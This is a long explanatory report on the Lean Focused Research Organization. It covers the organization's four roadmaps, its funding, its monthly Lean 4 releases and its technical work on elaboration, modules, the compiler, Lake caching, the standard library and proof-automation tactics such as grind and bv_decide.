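# The Lean FRO's roadmaps and what it has delivered for Lean 4

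## The organization, its four roadmaps and its monthly releases

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, and it checks every step of the proofs. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013, and the current version, Lean 4, was officially released in September 2023. Mathematicians use it to build Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics of well over a million lines. Software companies use Lean to prove that programs meet their specifications, and AI companies use it to check the proofs their models write.

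Since August 2023, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a small nonprofit, has done most of the development of Lean 4. It has published its plans in four roadmaps so far.

### How Lean processes a theorem

The example below, adapted from the Lean website, defines the factorial function and proves that the factorial of every natural number is greater than zero.

```
def factorial : Nat → Nat
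  | 0 => 1
  | k + 1 => (k + 1) * factorial k

theorem factorial_pos (n : Nat) : 0 < factorial n := by
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

Lean's parser reads this text, and the elaborator then turns it into complete, explicit terms in Lean's underlying logic. The elaborator has to fill in many details that a human reader supplies without noticing, for instance that the `0` in the theorem is a natural number and that `<` means the usual order on natural numbers.

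It also has to run the proof. The word `by` introduces tactics, commands that build part of a proof automatically. `induction n` splits the goal into two, showing that `factorial 0` is positive and showing that `factorial (k + 1)` is positive assuming `factorial k` is. The symbol `<;>` passes both goals to `grind`, a general-purpose automation tactic, which may use the definition of factorial. The definition reduces the first goal to 0 < 1 and the second to showing that a product of two positive numbers is positive.

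The result is a proof term. Lean uses one language for definitions and proofs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). A statement is a type, a proof is an object of that type, and checking a proof means checking that the object has that type. Here the object is roughly the induction principle for natural numbers, applied to the two smaller proofs that `grind` found.

The kernel, which has about 8,000 lines of C++ according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), performs that last check. Everything else in Lean only produces terms for the kernel to accept or reject, so a mistake in a tactic normally makes a proof fail rather than letting a false theorem through. For example, *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a recent fix for a case in which `grind` built proofs about integers that the kernel rejected.

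Lean's kernel checks a proof against its formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. This is one reason why *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, advises readers to run some tests on AI-generated Lean code before they trust it.

`factorial` is also a program, so the compiler then translates its definition into native code. The theorem adds nothing to that code, because its proof is no longer needed once the kernel has accepted it. Lake, the build system and package manager, fetches the packages that a project depends on, runs Lean on the files in import order, and stores the results for the next build. Users look for packages in Reservoir, the public registry that works with Lake.

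### Founders, money and mission

De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in July 2023 under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that hosts such organizations. The Lean FRO's *About* page lists de Moura, who also works at Amazon Web Services, as chief architect and Ullrich as head of engineering. The organization hired eleven people in its first year. Its first donors were mostly philanthropic: Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Richard Merkin and Founders Pledge.

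Later funding has come more from people and companies with an interest in AI. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, half to the Lean FRO for new features and half to a separate Mathlib Initiative. In February 2026 Harmonic, a startup whose AI model uses Lean to verify its answers, gave the Lean FRO $300,000, which it announced in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July 2026 Amazon announced the largest single donation in the Lean FRO's history. Amazon didn't disclose the amount, but being the largest implies that it exceeded Gerko's $5 million.

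Amazon is both the largest donor and the employer of the chief architect. Asked in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* why Lean should not just be an Amazon project, de Moura said that an independent nonprofit keeps the community of contributors growing. Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's automated reasoning group, added that open development lets users and auditors inspect the tools for themselves.

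The founders gave themselves five years, ending in mid-2028. In its Year 1 roadmap, the Lean FRO committed to making Lean scale to larger projects, making it easier to use, documenting it properly, automating more of the work of proving, and spreading its use in research, industry and teaching. It also planned to make Lean financially self-sustaining and eventually hand it to a foundation modeled on the Rust and Linux foundations. The foundation plan appears again in the Year 2 roadmap but not in the two later ones.

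### The four roadmaps

| Roadmap | Period | Structure | Code formatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | August 2023 to July 2024 | 23 deliverables, over five years | Number 19 |
| Year 2 | August 2024 to July 2025 | Eight areas | Absent |
| Year 3 | August 2025 to July 2026 | Eight areas | Due in the VS Code extension |
| Year 4, Part 1 | September 2026 to February 2027 | Eight headings | Still to ship |

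The Year 1 roadmap lists 23 deliverables, ranging from better error messages to a guide to metaprogramming, which means writing Lean code that builds or changes Lean code and proofs. The organization presented these deliverables as its course for five years, and marked three of them (a new code generator, a debugger and the metaprogramming guide) to start in Year 2 or later. It set a shorter list of priorities for the first year, including removing small annoyances, launching Reservoir, and letting users download prebuilt files instead of waiting for slow local builds.

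For Year 2 the Lean FRO switched to eight areas, each with a strategy and a short list of deliverables. Mathlib became an area of its own, with a plan to clear enough technical debt for the library to grow from 1.56 million lines to 10 million. Some commitments were conditional, such as the new code generator, which the team would deliver only if it had time.

In Year 3, the Lean FRO planned to finish the work it had begun in the first two years. Its largest item, a release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library, Std, now had a deadline of July 2026. The roadmap dropped the separate areas for Mathlib and AI and added ones for benchmarks, case studies and a new browser-based user experience.

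The Lean FRO stopped planning a year at a time with its fourth roadmap, saying that its field was changing too fast for anyone to commit that far ahead. The new roadmap runs for six months from September 2026, so no roadmap covers August 2026.

The change of pace has a lot to do with AI, and the roadmaps differ most in how they treat it. In Years 1 and 2 the organization saw its role in AI mainly as supplying outside teams with tools for extracting data from Lean projects, an interface that lets other programs operate Lean, and training datasets. In the fourth roadmap it runs three AI projects of its own.

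Tau Ceti, launched in July 2026, is a library of mathematics written by AI. Mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every contribution against public criteria before it can enter. Hex, also launched in July, is a family of computer algebra libraries for which the staff write the specifications and AI agents write the code and prove it correct. The organization considers the results competitive with the best unverified software, but its roadmap gives no figures. In August, Kim Morrison, a member of the team, launched Palomar, a registry of mathematical results that Lean has verified. Each entry contains the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments.

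A fourth item, listed under tooling, is lean-beam, the program through which AI agents interact with Lean. It is so far available as a preview, and the organization wants to distribute it with Lean because customers have asked for that. The team will not build the long-requested debugger for now because it believes agents already find and fix bugs well.

### The Year 1 metrics

In the first roadmap, the organization also chose five numbers to judge itself by: monthly active users, courses that use Lean, packages, the time needed to compile and check a million lines of code, and the "overhead factor", which is the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in prose. The organization said the overhead factor was often more than 20, because users had to spell out trivial steps by hand, and set a long-term target of 5 or less.

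In its review of the year, the Lean FRO reported growth of 49% in users, 372% in packages and 89% in courses, but published no base figures with them. Some of the increase in packages may come from a change of method, since the organization had planned to move its count from GitHub labels to Reservoir.

The two technical metrics did worse. Checking time was harder to improve than expected, and the team began redefining the measure. The team also proposed replacing the overhead factor because nobody could calculate it reliably. The review does not explain further, but the team had already acknowledged in the roadmap that the ratio varies greatly with the topic and its complexity, and that they were still working out how to measure it. The denominator also depends on how much detail the writer of the informal proof chooses to include. A research paper may give three lines to an argument that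 fills a page in a textbook, so the overhead factor of the same Lean proof can differ several-fold.

The target of 5 was the only number attached to the automation part of the organization's mission, and its later roadmaps list features instead. Readers can check whether a tactic shipped, but there is no longer an agreed test of whether formalizations of mathematics have become four times shorter, as the original goal implied.

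The review also reported that the team had been slow to answer new issues and had fixed fewer small annoyances than it wanted, that the reference manual was unfinished, and that Mathlib had had several performance regressions.

### A new version every month

The Lean FRO's roadmaps can be checked against its releases. The Lean community's post *first lean release*, about the first official version of Lean 4, described a plan to release a new version about once a month, with a release candidate early in the month and the stable version at the end.

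A release candidate is a trial version, published so that users can find problems before the stable release. It starts as one of the project's nightly builds. Lean's checklist, *Releasing a stable version*, requires the release manager to make sure that test branches of Mathlib and of Batteries, a community library of general-purpose code, have already moved to that build. The manager then splits the build off from ongoing development, so that it gets no new features.

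For example, the first candidate for version 4.34.0 came out on 10 August 2026, the same day as the final release of 4.33.0. A second followed on 21 August and the final version on 14 September, five weeks after the first candidate. Version 4.32.0 went faster. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.0-rc1* (2026) is dated 17 June, and the final release came on 13 July. Some versions need more candidates. Morrison (2025) directed users of 4.20.0 to its fifth candidate after several problems with the intermediate ones.

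In 2025 the organization made twelve such releases, from 4.15.0 on 4 January to 4.26.0 on 13 December. It mostly kept up this pace in 2026, with ten full releases by mid-November. Version 4.28.0 appeared on 17 February and 4.29.0 on 27 March, but 4.30.0 came sixty days later, on 26 May, with only two small patch releases in between. From June to November a new version arrived every month. The latest entry in the Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026), is for a release candidate dated 18 November, two days after the final 4.36.0.

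Patch releases, which correct a version already in use, have become more common. The official list has one for 2025 and six for 2026, including the emergency release of 28 July, the day the team fixed a bug that let the kernel accept a false proof.

### What the pace costs users

Every new version can break existing code. The release notes for 4.34.0 cover 159 changes and list the breaking ones separately, with instructions for repair. Many of these are mild. For example, the developers renamed the widely used lemma `if_pos` to `ite_eq_left` but kept the old name as an alias, so old proofs still work and only produce a warning. Other changes require users to edit their code. One function lost an unused parameter, so anyone who passed a value for it must delete that value wherever they used the function. Lean also no longer automatically unfolds the definition of `String.toList`, which turns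 a string into a list of characters, so proofs that relied on the unfolding need an explicit extra step.

In the previous month's release, 4.33.0, the developers changed a default in how Lean decides whether two expressions count as equal. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) identifies this as the change most likely to need attention when users update their code.

The work also accumulates along chains of packages, because a project cannot move to a new Lean release until the packages it depends on have moved. To ease this, the organization's standard template for mathematics projects, described in the Lean Language Reference, now includes a job that automatically upgrades a project to newer releases of Lean and Mathlib. The job cannot repair every proof that an upgrade breaks.

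De Moura defended the changes at a community meeting in January 2026. He argued that some design mistakes become apparent only at the scale of Mathlib, and that it is better to fix them early than to build on them. He promised that 2026 would be the last year with significant changes to the language and the standard library, and that breaking changes would be rare afterwards. In the meantime, the team would flag breaking changes in the release notes, mark old functions as deprecated before removing them, and write migration guides.

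In January de Moura expected the standard library to be complete within the year, with stable interfaces. This can't be checked before 2027, but the fourth roadmap already makes it look less likely. The plan for the period to February 2027 is to bring the library's basic modules "close to stabilization" while the advanced parts keep changing rapidly.

### The code formatter

The code formatter, a small tool, illustrates how an item moves through the roadmaps. A formatter rewrites source text in one consistent layout without changing its meaning, so people working on large projects avoid many arguments about spaces and line breaks. Lean needs an unusual formatter because users can add their own notation to the language, and no fixed set of layout rules covers it.

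The formatter was number 19 of the 23 deliverables in the Year 1 roadmap. It had no named leader, and the organization described it as suitable for outside contributors. The Year 2 roadmap omitted it. In Year 3 it returned as a firm commitment, to be fully integrated into the VS Code extension. Rothgang (2025), in *Discussion*, asked on the community's chat whether it still made sense to write formatting checks for Mathlib. Marc Huisinga of the Lean FRO replied that it did, since the formatter would "hopefully be fully functional by the end of year 3", which meant July 2026.

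One shortcut was to reuse Lean's pretty printer, which turns internal terms back into readable text. Henrik Böving objected in the same discussion that its output often doesn't match the syntax the author wrote. vanhulle (2026) tried it anyway and reported in *Built-in Lean formatter* that his version worked fairly reliably. Another user soon found that each run added four spaces to the second line of a multi-line string, which changes the program, not just its layout. Vanhulle traced the fault to Lean's existing code and fixed it in his copy.

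A few hours before that bug report, the mathematician Patrick Massot had told Vanhulle that the Lean FRO was "very actively" writing a formatter. Vanhulle answered that he had seen this in the yearly goals for years but had never found the code. Massot replied that the roadmaps describe what the team would like to do, not what it is working on.

The team had not released its official formatter by the end of July 2026, and in the fourth roadmap it plans to do so by February 2027. As far as the public record shows, the formatter had still not shipped at the start of December 2026. An independent formatter on Reservoir, *lean-fmt*, partly fills the gap. It changes a file only if it can prove that the new text is the same program, and its author has to publish a separate release for every version of Lean.

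## Faster processing of large projects: elaborator, modules, compiler and Lake

Mathlib had 1.56 million lines in June 2024, and the Lean FRO's goal is 10 million. As the library grows, reprocessing all of it for each new version of Lean takes longer, and a user who edits one file waits longer while Lean reprocesses the files that depend on it.

*A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that a build of Mathlib's more than 9,000 files took nine and a half minutes on an AMD server processor. The build kept the equivalent of 23 cores busy, so a single core would have needed more than three and a half hours. Lake processes independent files at the same time, but it can't start on a file until that file's imports have finished, so a long chain of imports sets a minimum build time however many cores the machine has. To go faster, Lean has to do less work per file or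 start it sooner.

### Incremental and parallel elaboration

A tactic proof is a series of steps, each starting from the state the previous one left. If an author edits the eighth step of ten, the first seven still give the same results. The Lean FRO promised in its Year 1 roadmap to exploit this, and Lean now keeps the results of earlier steps and resumes at the edit. Later steps run again because their starting state may have changed.

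Lean determines what to reuse by comparing the text above the change, without checking whether an edit matters, and this made it oversensitive. Until August 2026, starting a new line after a tactic could make Lean rerun that tactic and lose the progress of everything after it. Version 4.33.0 fixed this, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0*. Tactics that contain other tactics need their own support for incremental processing, and the developers are still adding it case by case.

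Lean normally loses these saved results when it exits. Version 4.32.0 added experimental command-line options that write the elaboration state to a file and load it in a later run, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.0* (2026) describes. In its fourth roadmap, the team plans to combine this with lean-beam, the program for AI agents, but it has not yet settled the design.

Parallel elaboration, also a Year 1 promise, is possible because later declarations need only a theorem's statement, not its proof. Once Lean has elaborated the statement, it can process the proof in the background while it moves on to the rest of the file. Each declaration has separate slots for its statement and its full contents, so code that reads only the statement doesn't wait for the proof. The team did the groundwork in *v4.17.0* (March 2025), which let the kernel check finished proofs while the elaborator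 continued. By April 2026 Lean also ran proofs, style checks and compilation in parallel.

Older tools needed changes. The tactic `exact?` searches for a known theorem that proves the goal. Until version 4.33.0, the way it went through the current file's declarations forced it to wait for the kernel to check all the earlier proofs, so it could appear to hang in a long file.

### Transparency: how far Lean unfolds definitions

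Much of the elaborator's time goes into deciding whether two expressions are equal by definition. Lean can always unfold more definitions to find out, but in a library with deep layers of algebra that becomes expensive. Transparency limits how far it goes. The following example is adapted from the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026):

```
def x : Nat := 5

example : x = 5 := rfl       -- succeeds
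example : x = 5 := by simp   -- fails
```

The first proof works because `rfl` compares the two sides at the default level, where Lean replaces `x` with 5. The simplifier `simp` works at a lower level, called reducible, and does not replace `x` unless its author has marked it as safe to unfold.

Until 2026, Lean made a large exception for implicit arguments, which it had inherited from Lean 3. Implicit arguments are ones that Lean fills in and the user never sees. When a user writes `a + b`, for example, they include the type of number and the addition operation for that type. Lean compared these arguments at the default level even if a tactic had asked for the lower one, so a `simp` step that looked simple could trigger a lot of unfolding.

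The exception also hid mistakes. Suppose a library defines `D` as another name for the natural numbers and reuses one of their operations for `D`. If that operation still refers to `Nat` internally, some proofs will work only when Lean unfolds `D`. The exception let Lean do so silently, and libraries came to depend on this unfolding.

The developers removed the exception in version 4.29.0 (March 2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) calls the change "quite disruptive" and offers two remedies. Users can mark a definition so that Lean unfolds it in implicit arguments but not elsewhere, or they can set an option that restores the old behavior for a whole project or a single declaration.

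Mathlib needed the option in many places. In *Adapting Mathlib to `v4.29.0-rc1`*, Morrison (2026) acknowledged the disruption and said that many, but not all, of the failures pointed to problems in Mathlib. Others required further fixes in Lean. After the update, a short proof about searching a list stopped working for Shubakur Mitra, who posted it on the community's chat. `simp` could no longer finish it, although a direct rewrite with a lemma about the first element still made progress. The first advice he got was to turn the old behavior back on. Mathlib's scripts can now do this automatically, adding the option wherever it repairs a failure and removing it where it is no longer needed.

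Version 4.33.0 extended the stricter rule to the check that a placeholder and the value filling it have the same type. In many cases, Lean now unfolds less during this check. When this breaks existing code, usually a lemma no longer applies. Users can switch the option off, but a lasting fix requires finding out why the types match only after extra unfolding, which can take much longer.

In February 2026 Morrison quoted Henrik Böving's finding that the number of instructions needed to build Mathlib had returned to its level of three months earlier, although the library had grown by around 150,000 lines. This is encouraging evidence of a speed gain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new rule, because Böving credited versions 4.28 and 4.29 together and Mathlib was using the old behavior in many files at the time.

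The next target is type class inference, the search by which Lean finds those hidden operations. The Lean FRO has a prototype that stores earlier answers for reuse, and says it brings significant gains across Mathlib. The organization plans to make the prototype a permanent part of Lean by February 2027.

### The module system

Without a module system, importing a Lean file means loading everything in it, including proofs that no other file will ever look at. A correction to one of those proofs also makes Lake rebuild every file that depends on it, directly or through others. The module system separates what a file offers to others from what it keeps to itself. Here is the factorial file from the previous section as a module:

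```
module

@[expose] public def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | k + 1 => (k + 1) * factorial k

public theorem factorial_pos (n : Nat) : 0 < factorial n := by
  induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The first line opts the file into the module system, which makes every declaration private unless it is marked `public`. Marking a definition `public` shares only its name and type with other files. Adding `@[expose]` also shares its body, so that proofs in those files can unfold it. Proofs always stay private, so rewriting the proof of `factorial_pos` doesn't cause any other file to rebuild.

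Imports are private by default as well. If file C imports B and B imports A, Lake rebuilds B when A's public part changes. It rebuilds C only if B's public part also changes.

According to Ullrich, 64% of Mathlib's data is private, and leaving it out reduced the memory needed to import the whole library by 48%. De Moura described the same reduction as a drop from 6 GB to 3 GB. That difference matters on a laptop, where Lean may be processing several files at once.

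The module system arrived later than planned. It was number 11 in the Year 1 roadmap and a firm deliverable for Year 2, which ended in July 2025. Version 4.22.0 included it as an experiment two weeks later (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.22.0*, 2025). The abstract of de Moura's January 2026 talk lists it among the features released in 2025.

Hiding proofs caused a problem for `#print axioms`, the command that lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem. Lean has to look inside the proof to find them, but an importing file no longer loads the proof. Since version 4.30.0, Lean works out the list when it saves a file and stores it with the results.

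Some possible savings are still to come. The compiler's output counts as public and changes more often than the rest, so the developers are moving compilation into a separate build step. They also want users to download only the parts of a package they need, and may start processing dependent files as soon as the public part of an import is ready.

### The compiler and the debugger

Lean's tactics and elaborator are Lean programs, as are Mathlib's many extensions, so a better compiler also speeds up proof checking. The old compiler was written in C++. Work on a replacement in Lean began in late 2022, then stopped until 2025. The team had made the replacement only a conditional goal for Year 2. It switched to the new compiler in June 2025 and released it with version 4.22.0 that August. Only the kernel and the runtime (the support code that every compiled Lean program needs) are still in C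 and C++.

Much of the later work concerned memory. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. If the count is one, Lean can also change the object in place, which avoids copying every element of a large array. The drawback is that the program has to keep updating the counts as it passes objects around.

A borrow annotation removes some of this work by marking an argument that a function only reads. The caller stays responsible for the object, so the function doesn't change its reference count. Since version 4.30.0, programmers can write these annotations themselves, though the compiler may override one to preserve a tail call, a final function call that reuses the current stack space. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0* (2026), annotating one widely used argument in Lean's own code reduced reference counting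 throughout its metaprogramming system.

Version 4.30.0 also completed the new compiler's back end. Until then, the new compiler had relied on older stages for the last steps before producing C code. A rewrite of one of those stages made binaries about 15% smaller and programs slightly faster. This was partial progress toward the Year 3 goal of significantly smaller binaries.

The Lean FRO promised stack-allocated objects for Year 3 but did not deliver them. A program can create and discard these with less work than ordinary objects, because their memory is freed automatically when the function that created them returns. In its fourth roadmap, the FRO plans to work on the design first and start the implementation at the beginning of 2027, arguing that such deep changes shouldn't be rushed.

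The debugger has been delayed for longer. The team planned to start it in Year 2 or 3 because it depended on the new code generator, and the Lean FRO already listed it as postponed in slides for a November 2023 community meeting. The new code generator was in place by the fourth roadmap, but the team still decided against a debugger for now. It cited its confidence in AI agents and argued that the work would occupy scarce compiler engineers with something that "matters less every month". The roadmap includes no measurements to support this, and the argument applies little to programmers who don't use agents.

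Version 4.30.0 introduced a partial substitute, `idbg`, an experimental command that a programmer places inside a program. It connects the running program to the editor and evaluates an expression with the actual values at that point. The programmer can then change the expression and see the new result while the program waits. Only one `idbg` command can be active at a time, and the developers hadn't tested it on Windows or macOS.

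### Lake, Reservoir and reusable builds

The quickest way to build a file is to reuse a result that somebody has already computed. To check that a stored result matches what a new build would produce, Lake computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that could affect the outcome, including the source text, settings and imports. If the cache has a result for that hash, Lake fetches it. Otherwise, it runs Lean and records the new result.

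Lake also identifies stored files by their contents, because a fingerprint based only on sources would cause unnecessary rebuilds. If someone rewrites a proof in file A without changing A's public part, the source-based fingerprint of file B, which imports A, changes even though compiling B would produce the same result. In April 2026 Ullrich described work on using content identification to reuse B's result even when files it directly or indirectly imports have changed.

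Since version 4.33.0, if Lean produces identical files on two machines, Lake packs them into identical archives, so a cache service needs to keep only one copy.

Reservoir was to provide the downloadable builds planned for Year 1. It would store prebuilt files for every registered package and show which packages were compatible and which had broken. A year later the team had still not finished this build cache, and it withdrew an attempt at it in October 2024.

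The replacement came in stages. Version 4.22.0 added a local cache, off by default, that lets several copies of a project on one computer share their results. This helps users who switch between branches. The `lake cache` command for remote storage followed later in 2025, and the team intends it to succeed Mathlib's own tool. Since version 4.30.0 of May 2026, Lake can fetch missing files from a remote cache during an ordinary build, which fulfilled the Year 1 promise nearly two years after Year 1 ended. Lake gets all the files' addresses from Reservoir in a single request and downloads several files at once.

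The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* lists fixes for two reliability problems with the cache. Before that version, a failed transfer could leave a damaged file in the local cache and break later builds. Some builds also failed because of a cache problem even when Lean could have compiled the files itself.

Lake also gained version ranges, which the Lean FRO had promised for Year 3. Previously, a project had to name a particular version of each package. Since Lean 4.26.0, released in December 2025, a project can accept any version in a range, such as 1.2.3 to 1.2.8. Running `lake update` looks up the available versions in Reservoir and selects the newest one in the range, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.26.0* (2025). De Moura also reported experimental support for using several versions of one package in the same project.

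Ranges are less useful for packages tied to one version of Lean, of which Mathlib is the main example. Lean 4.30.0 added a setting that lets such packages declare this restriction. A project that depends on Mathlib still has to find versions of its other packages that work with the same version of Lean.

### Speed measurements and the benchmark dashboard

For the overall cost of processing Mathlib, de Moura reported how many fewer processor instructions a full build took with each of six releases:

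| Release | Date | Fall in instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 4.17.0 | March 2025 | 2.3% |
| 4.20.0 | June 2025 | 2.7% |
| 4.21.0 | June 2025 | 9.7% |
| 4.24.0 | October 2025 | 2.9% |
| 4.26.0 | December 2025 | 2.8% |
| 4.27.0 | January 2026 | 2.2% |

These improvements compound to about 21%. The largest single contribution, 8.1 points of the 9.7% in version 4.21.0, came from a change by Jovan Gerbscheid, who is outside the organization. Without it, the total would be about 14%. The list includes only releases that brought an improvement, so the net change over the period may be smaller.

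Instruction counts are steadier than running times, which vary with the machine and what else is running on it. But they don't capture the main benefit of parallel elaboration, which shortens the wait by spreading the same work over more cores.

Lean 4.32.0 cut the time to import Mathlib by about 10% by fixing a slowdown in the index that Lean uses to find lemmas matching a given expression. Adding entries to the index took disproportionately longer as it grew, so the slowdown was worst for the largest libraries.

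The most dramatic improvement came in version 4.34.0, in the step where Lean replaces the placeholders in a proof with their final values. When a proof referred repeatedly to certain hypotheses, Lean used to process the same values again and again, and the work grew exponentially. One test case had used more than 41 GB of memory, and after the fix it finished in about 1.2 seconds. That case was extreme, but the bug also affected ordinary mathematics, and one Mathlib file needed 55% fewer instructions after the fix.

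To catch such problems early, the Lean FRO promised a public dashboard for Year 3 with daily performance runs. The new benchmarking system, at radar.lean-lang.org, covers both Lean and Mathlib. While working on version 4.32.0, the developers merged a change to a program verification tactic after the change had passed its benchmarks. The dashboard then showed large slowdowns, so they withdrew the change and later merged a new version.

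Benchmark results are sometimes misleading. While preparing version 4.33.0, the developers complicated the rules for passing options to the parser because a benchmark seemed to show a slowdown. They later concluded that the slowdown was almost certainly noise and restored the simpler rules. In its fourth roadmap, the Lean FRO plans to extend this kind of testing to other Lean projects, so that their developers can also see when a new release makes their code slower.

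## The standard library, proof automation and documentation

### A library with proofs

Std, the standard library that ships with Lean, contains basic data types and functions together with theorems about them. One of these types is the hash map, which stores values under keys and finds them quickly by computing a number, the hash, from each key. Most languages have one, and programmers rely on the developers having tested it. In Lean they can also prove facts about it:

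```
import Std.Data.HashMap

example (m : Std.HashMap String Nat) :
    (m.insert "x" 5)["x"]? = some 5 := by simp
```

Storing 5 under the key "x" in a map `m` and then looking up "x" gives 5, whatever `m` already contains. The simplifier `simp` proves this with a theorem in Std that holds for every map, key and value. Another theorem guarantees that the insertion doesn't change the values stored under other keys. People verifying programs can rely on these theorems without knowing how the map is laid out in memory. The developers can also redesign the map without breaking those people's proofs, as long as they reprove the same theorems.

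Until 2024, Std was the name of a community library. That year the developers moved a large fraction of it into Lean's own repository, as Lean's *Releases* records, and Batteries became the home for community contributions. By January 2026, according to de Moura, the standard library had verified hash maps and tree maps (which keep their keys in order), along with iterators, ranges and slices. The developers were still proving theorems about basic string operations, such as splitting a string or reading a number from it, when they released version 4.30.0 in May.

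Networking came last. Std's asynchronous I/O, which lets a program do other work while it waits for the network, builds on libuv, an established C library. According to notes from the January 2026 community meeting, in Morrison's thread on the Lean chat, the team had written an HTTP server but not yet merged it. The server's basic data types arrived in version 4.30.0 and the server itself in 4.31.0 (June 2026), which met the Year 3 promise of an HTTP server a month early. In 4.31.0 the team also moved the asynchronous and HTTP modules out of Lean's internal code and into the public library. Version 4.32.0 linked the encryption library OpenSSL into Lean, and 4.34.0 added support for following redirects to the HTTP client.

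### Floating-point numbers

Until August 2026, Lean could calculate with floating-point numbers but could prove almost nothing about them, because the type had no logical definition. Version 4.33.0 supplied one, which the developers compared with the processor's own arithmetic on cases from Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite. Lean can now prove a well-known oddity of computer arithmetic:

```
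example : 0.1 + 0.2 != 0.3 := rfl
```

Proofs about floating-point numbers need some care because Lean has two kinds of equality. The programming test (`==`) follows the floating-point standard, under which NaN ("not a number") differs from itself and 0.0 equals -0.0. Logical equality (`=`) compares the bits, so NaN equals itself and 0.0 differs from -0.0.

According to the Lean Language Reference, the developers deliberately left a full theory of floating-point arithmetic to other libraries, which can now connect their theorems to Lean's built-in type. The model doesn't change how compiled programs run.

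### The road to Std 1.0

The Lean FRO said its Year 3 release candidate for Std 1.0 would contain all the fundamental modules, fully specified and verified. It also promised a document on the library's scope and a policy for keeping it stable.

The library was still changing when the deadline came in July 2026. In that month's release, the developers removed one of the types for dates and times and gave its name to another, so programs that used either had to change. They announced no release candidate in the highlights of the releases from June to September. The Lean FRO doesn't mention version 1.0 in its fourth roadmap, and now aims only to bring the basic modules near a stable state. It plans more automatic checks, numerical measures of library quality, and wider use of Grove, its tool for tracking whether the library is consistent. These plans give no sign of a release candidate before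 February 2027.

Users still find gaps. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) needed a bitset, which stores a set of small numbers using one bit for each. He found none in Lean and wrote his own. Its type fixes the number of 64-bit words, and one field holds a proof that the unused bits of the last word are zero, so nobody can construct an invalid bitset. But Lean's general-purpose vector stores each word as a separate object, so matching the memory use of his Rust version would have required a specialized array type.

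### How `grind` works

`grind` is the main proof automation tactic that the team has built. It came out in August 2025 with version 4.22.0. De Moura compares it to a whiteboard on which several engines write down facts for one another. This example is adapted from one on Lean's website:

```
example (k : Nat) : 0 < match k with
  | 0     => 3
  | m + 1 => k + m := by
  grind
```

The expression after `0 <` equals 3 if `k` is 0, and `k + m` if `k` is `m + 1`. `grind` assumes the opposite of the goal, that the expression is 0, and looks for a contradiction. The expression's value depends on `k`, so `grind` splits the problem into two cases. If `k` is 0, the expression is 3, which contradicts the assumption. If `k` is `m + 1`, `grind` merges the two terms, treating them as the same from then on, and its arithmetic solver finds that `k + m` can't be 0. Both cases contradict the assumption, so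 the original statement is true.

Once `grind` has merged `a` and `b`, it also merges `f a` and `f b` for any function `f`. Logicians call this congruence closure.

Many proofs also need known theorems. `grind` searches the whiteboard for terms that fit a theorem's pattern, fills in the theorem's variables and adds the result to the whiteboard. In the factorial proof from the first section, the term `factorial (k + 1)` fits the second line of the definition, so `grind` adds the equation `factorial (k + 1) = (k + 1) * factorial k`.

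Library authors mark the theorems that `grind` should try, but marking too many slows it down because each new fact can lead to others. For version 4.33.0, the developers changed the markings for containers so that `grind` uses a theorem linking two kinds of container only if both already appear among the facts it has collected.

Several solvers handle linear arithmetic on integers, polynomial equations and fields. According to the Lean Language Reference, the team added one in October 2025 for operations such as `max`, where order and grouping don't matter.

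De Moura counted more than 2,800 occurrences of `grind` in Mathlib in January 2026, five months after its release. This is fast adoption, although the count may include annotations on theorems as well as uses in proofs. The count also doesn't measure how much shorter the proofs became, which was the purpose of the abandoned overhead factor.

### From `omega` to `lia`

The Lean FRO's first big automation tactic was `omega`, from Year 1. It proves statements about integers that involve only addition, multiplication by constants, and comparison. According to the release notes for version 4.22.0 in the Lean Language Reference, the integer solver in `grind` supersedes `omega`. When the new solver finds no contradiction, it can also construct a model, which is a set of values that satisfies all the known facts.

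Replacing `omega` took longer in practice. The tactic `lia` runs the integer solver without the rest of `grind`, and until August 2026 it couldn't use the definitions of `min` and `max`. It therefore couldn't prove that the smaller of two numbers is at most the larger, which `omega` could. Version 4.33.0 fixed this problem, which the developers called the most common case where users couldn't simply replace `omega` with `lia`.

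### `bv_decide` and the SAT solver

Processors work with numbers of a fixed width, such as 8 or 64 bits, and many errors in low-level software come from arithmetic whose results don't fit in that width. Lean 4.12.0 (October 2024) introduced `bv_decide` for proving statements about fixed-width numbers.

`bv_decide` replaces each 8-bit number with eight true-or-false variables and each operation with a logical circuit. For addition, the lowest bit of the result is true if exactly one of the two lowest input bits is true, and there is a carry if both are. The tactic then adds the negation of the claim and passes the resulting formula to CaDiCaL, a SAT solver (a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true). If CaDiCaL finds such values, they are a counterexample to the claim. If there are none, CaDiCaL produces a certificate, a record of the steps that rule out every possibility.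 A checker that the team wrote and verified in Lean checks each certificate, so a bug in CaDiCaL can't produce a false theorem.

De Moura reported in January 2026 that `bv_decide` solved 96% of the bitvector problems in SMT-LIB, a standard collection of benchmarks. The best solver, Bitwuzla, solved 99%. Using a verified checker therefore sacrifices little coverage, though Bitwuzla leaves only about a quarter as many problems unsolved.

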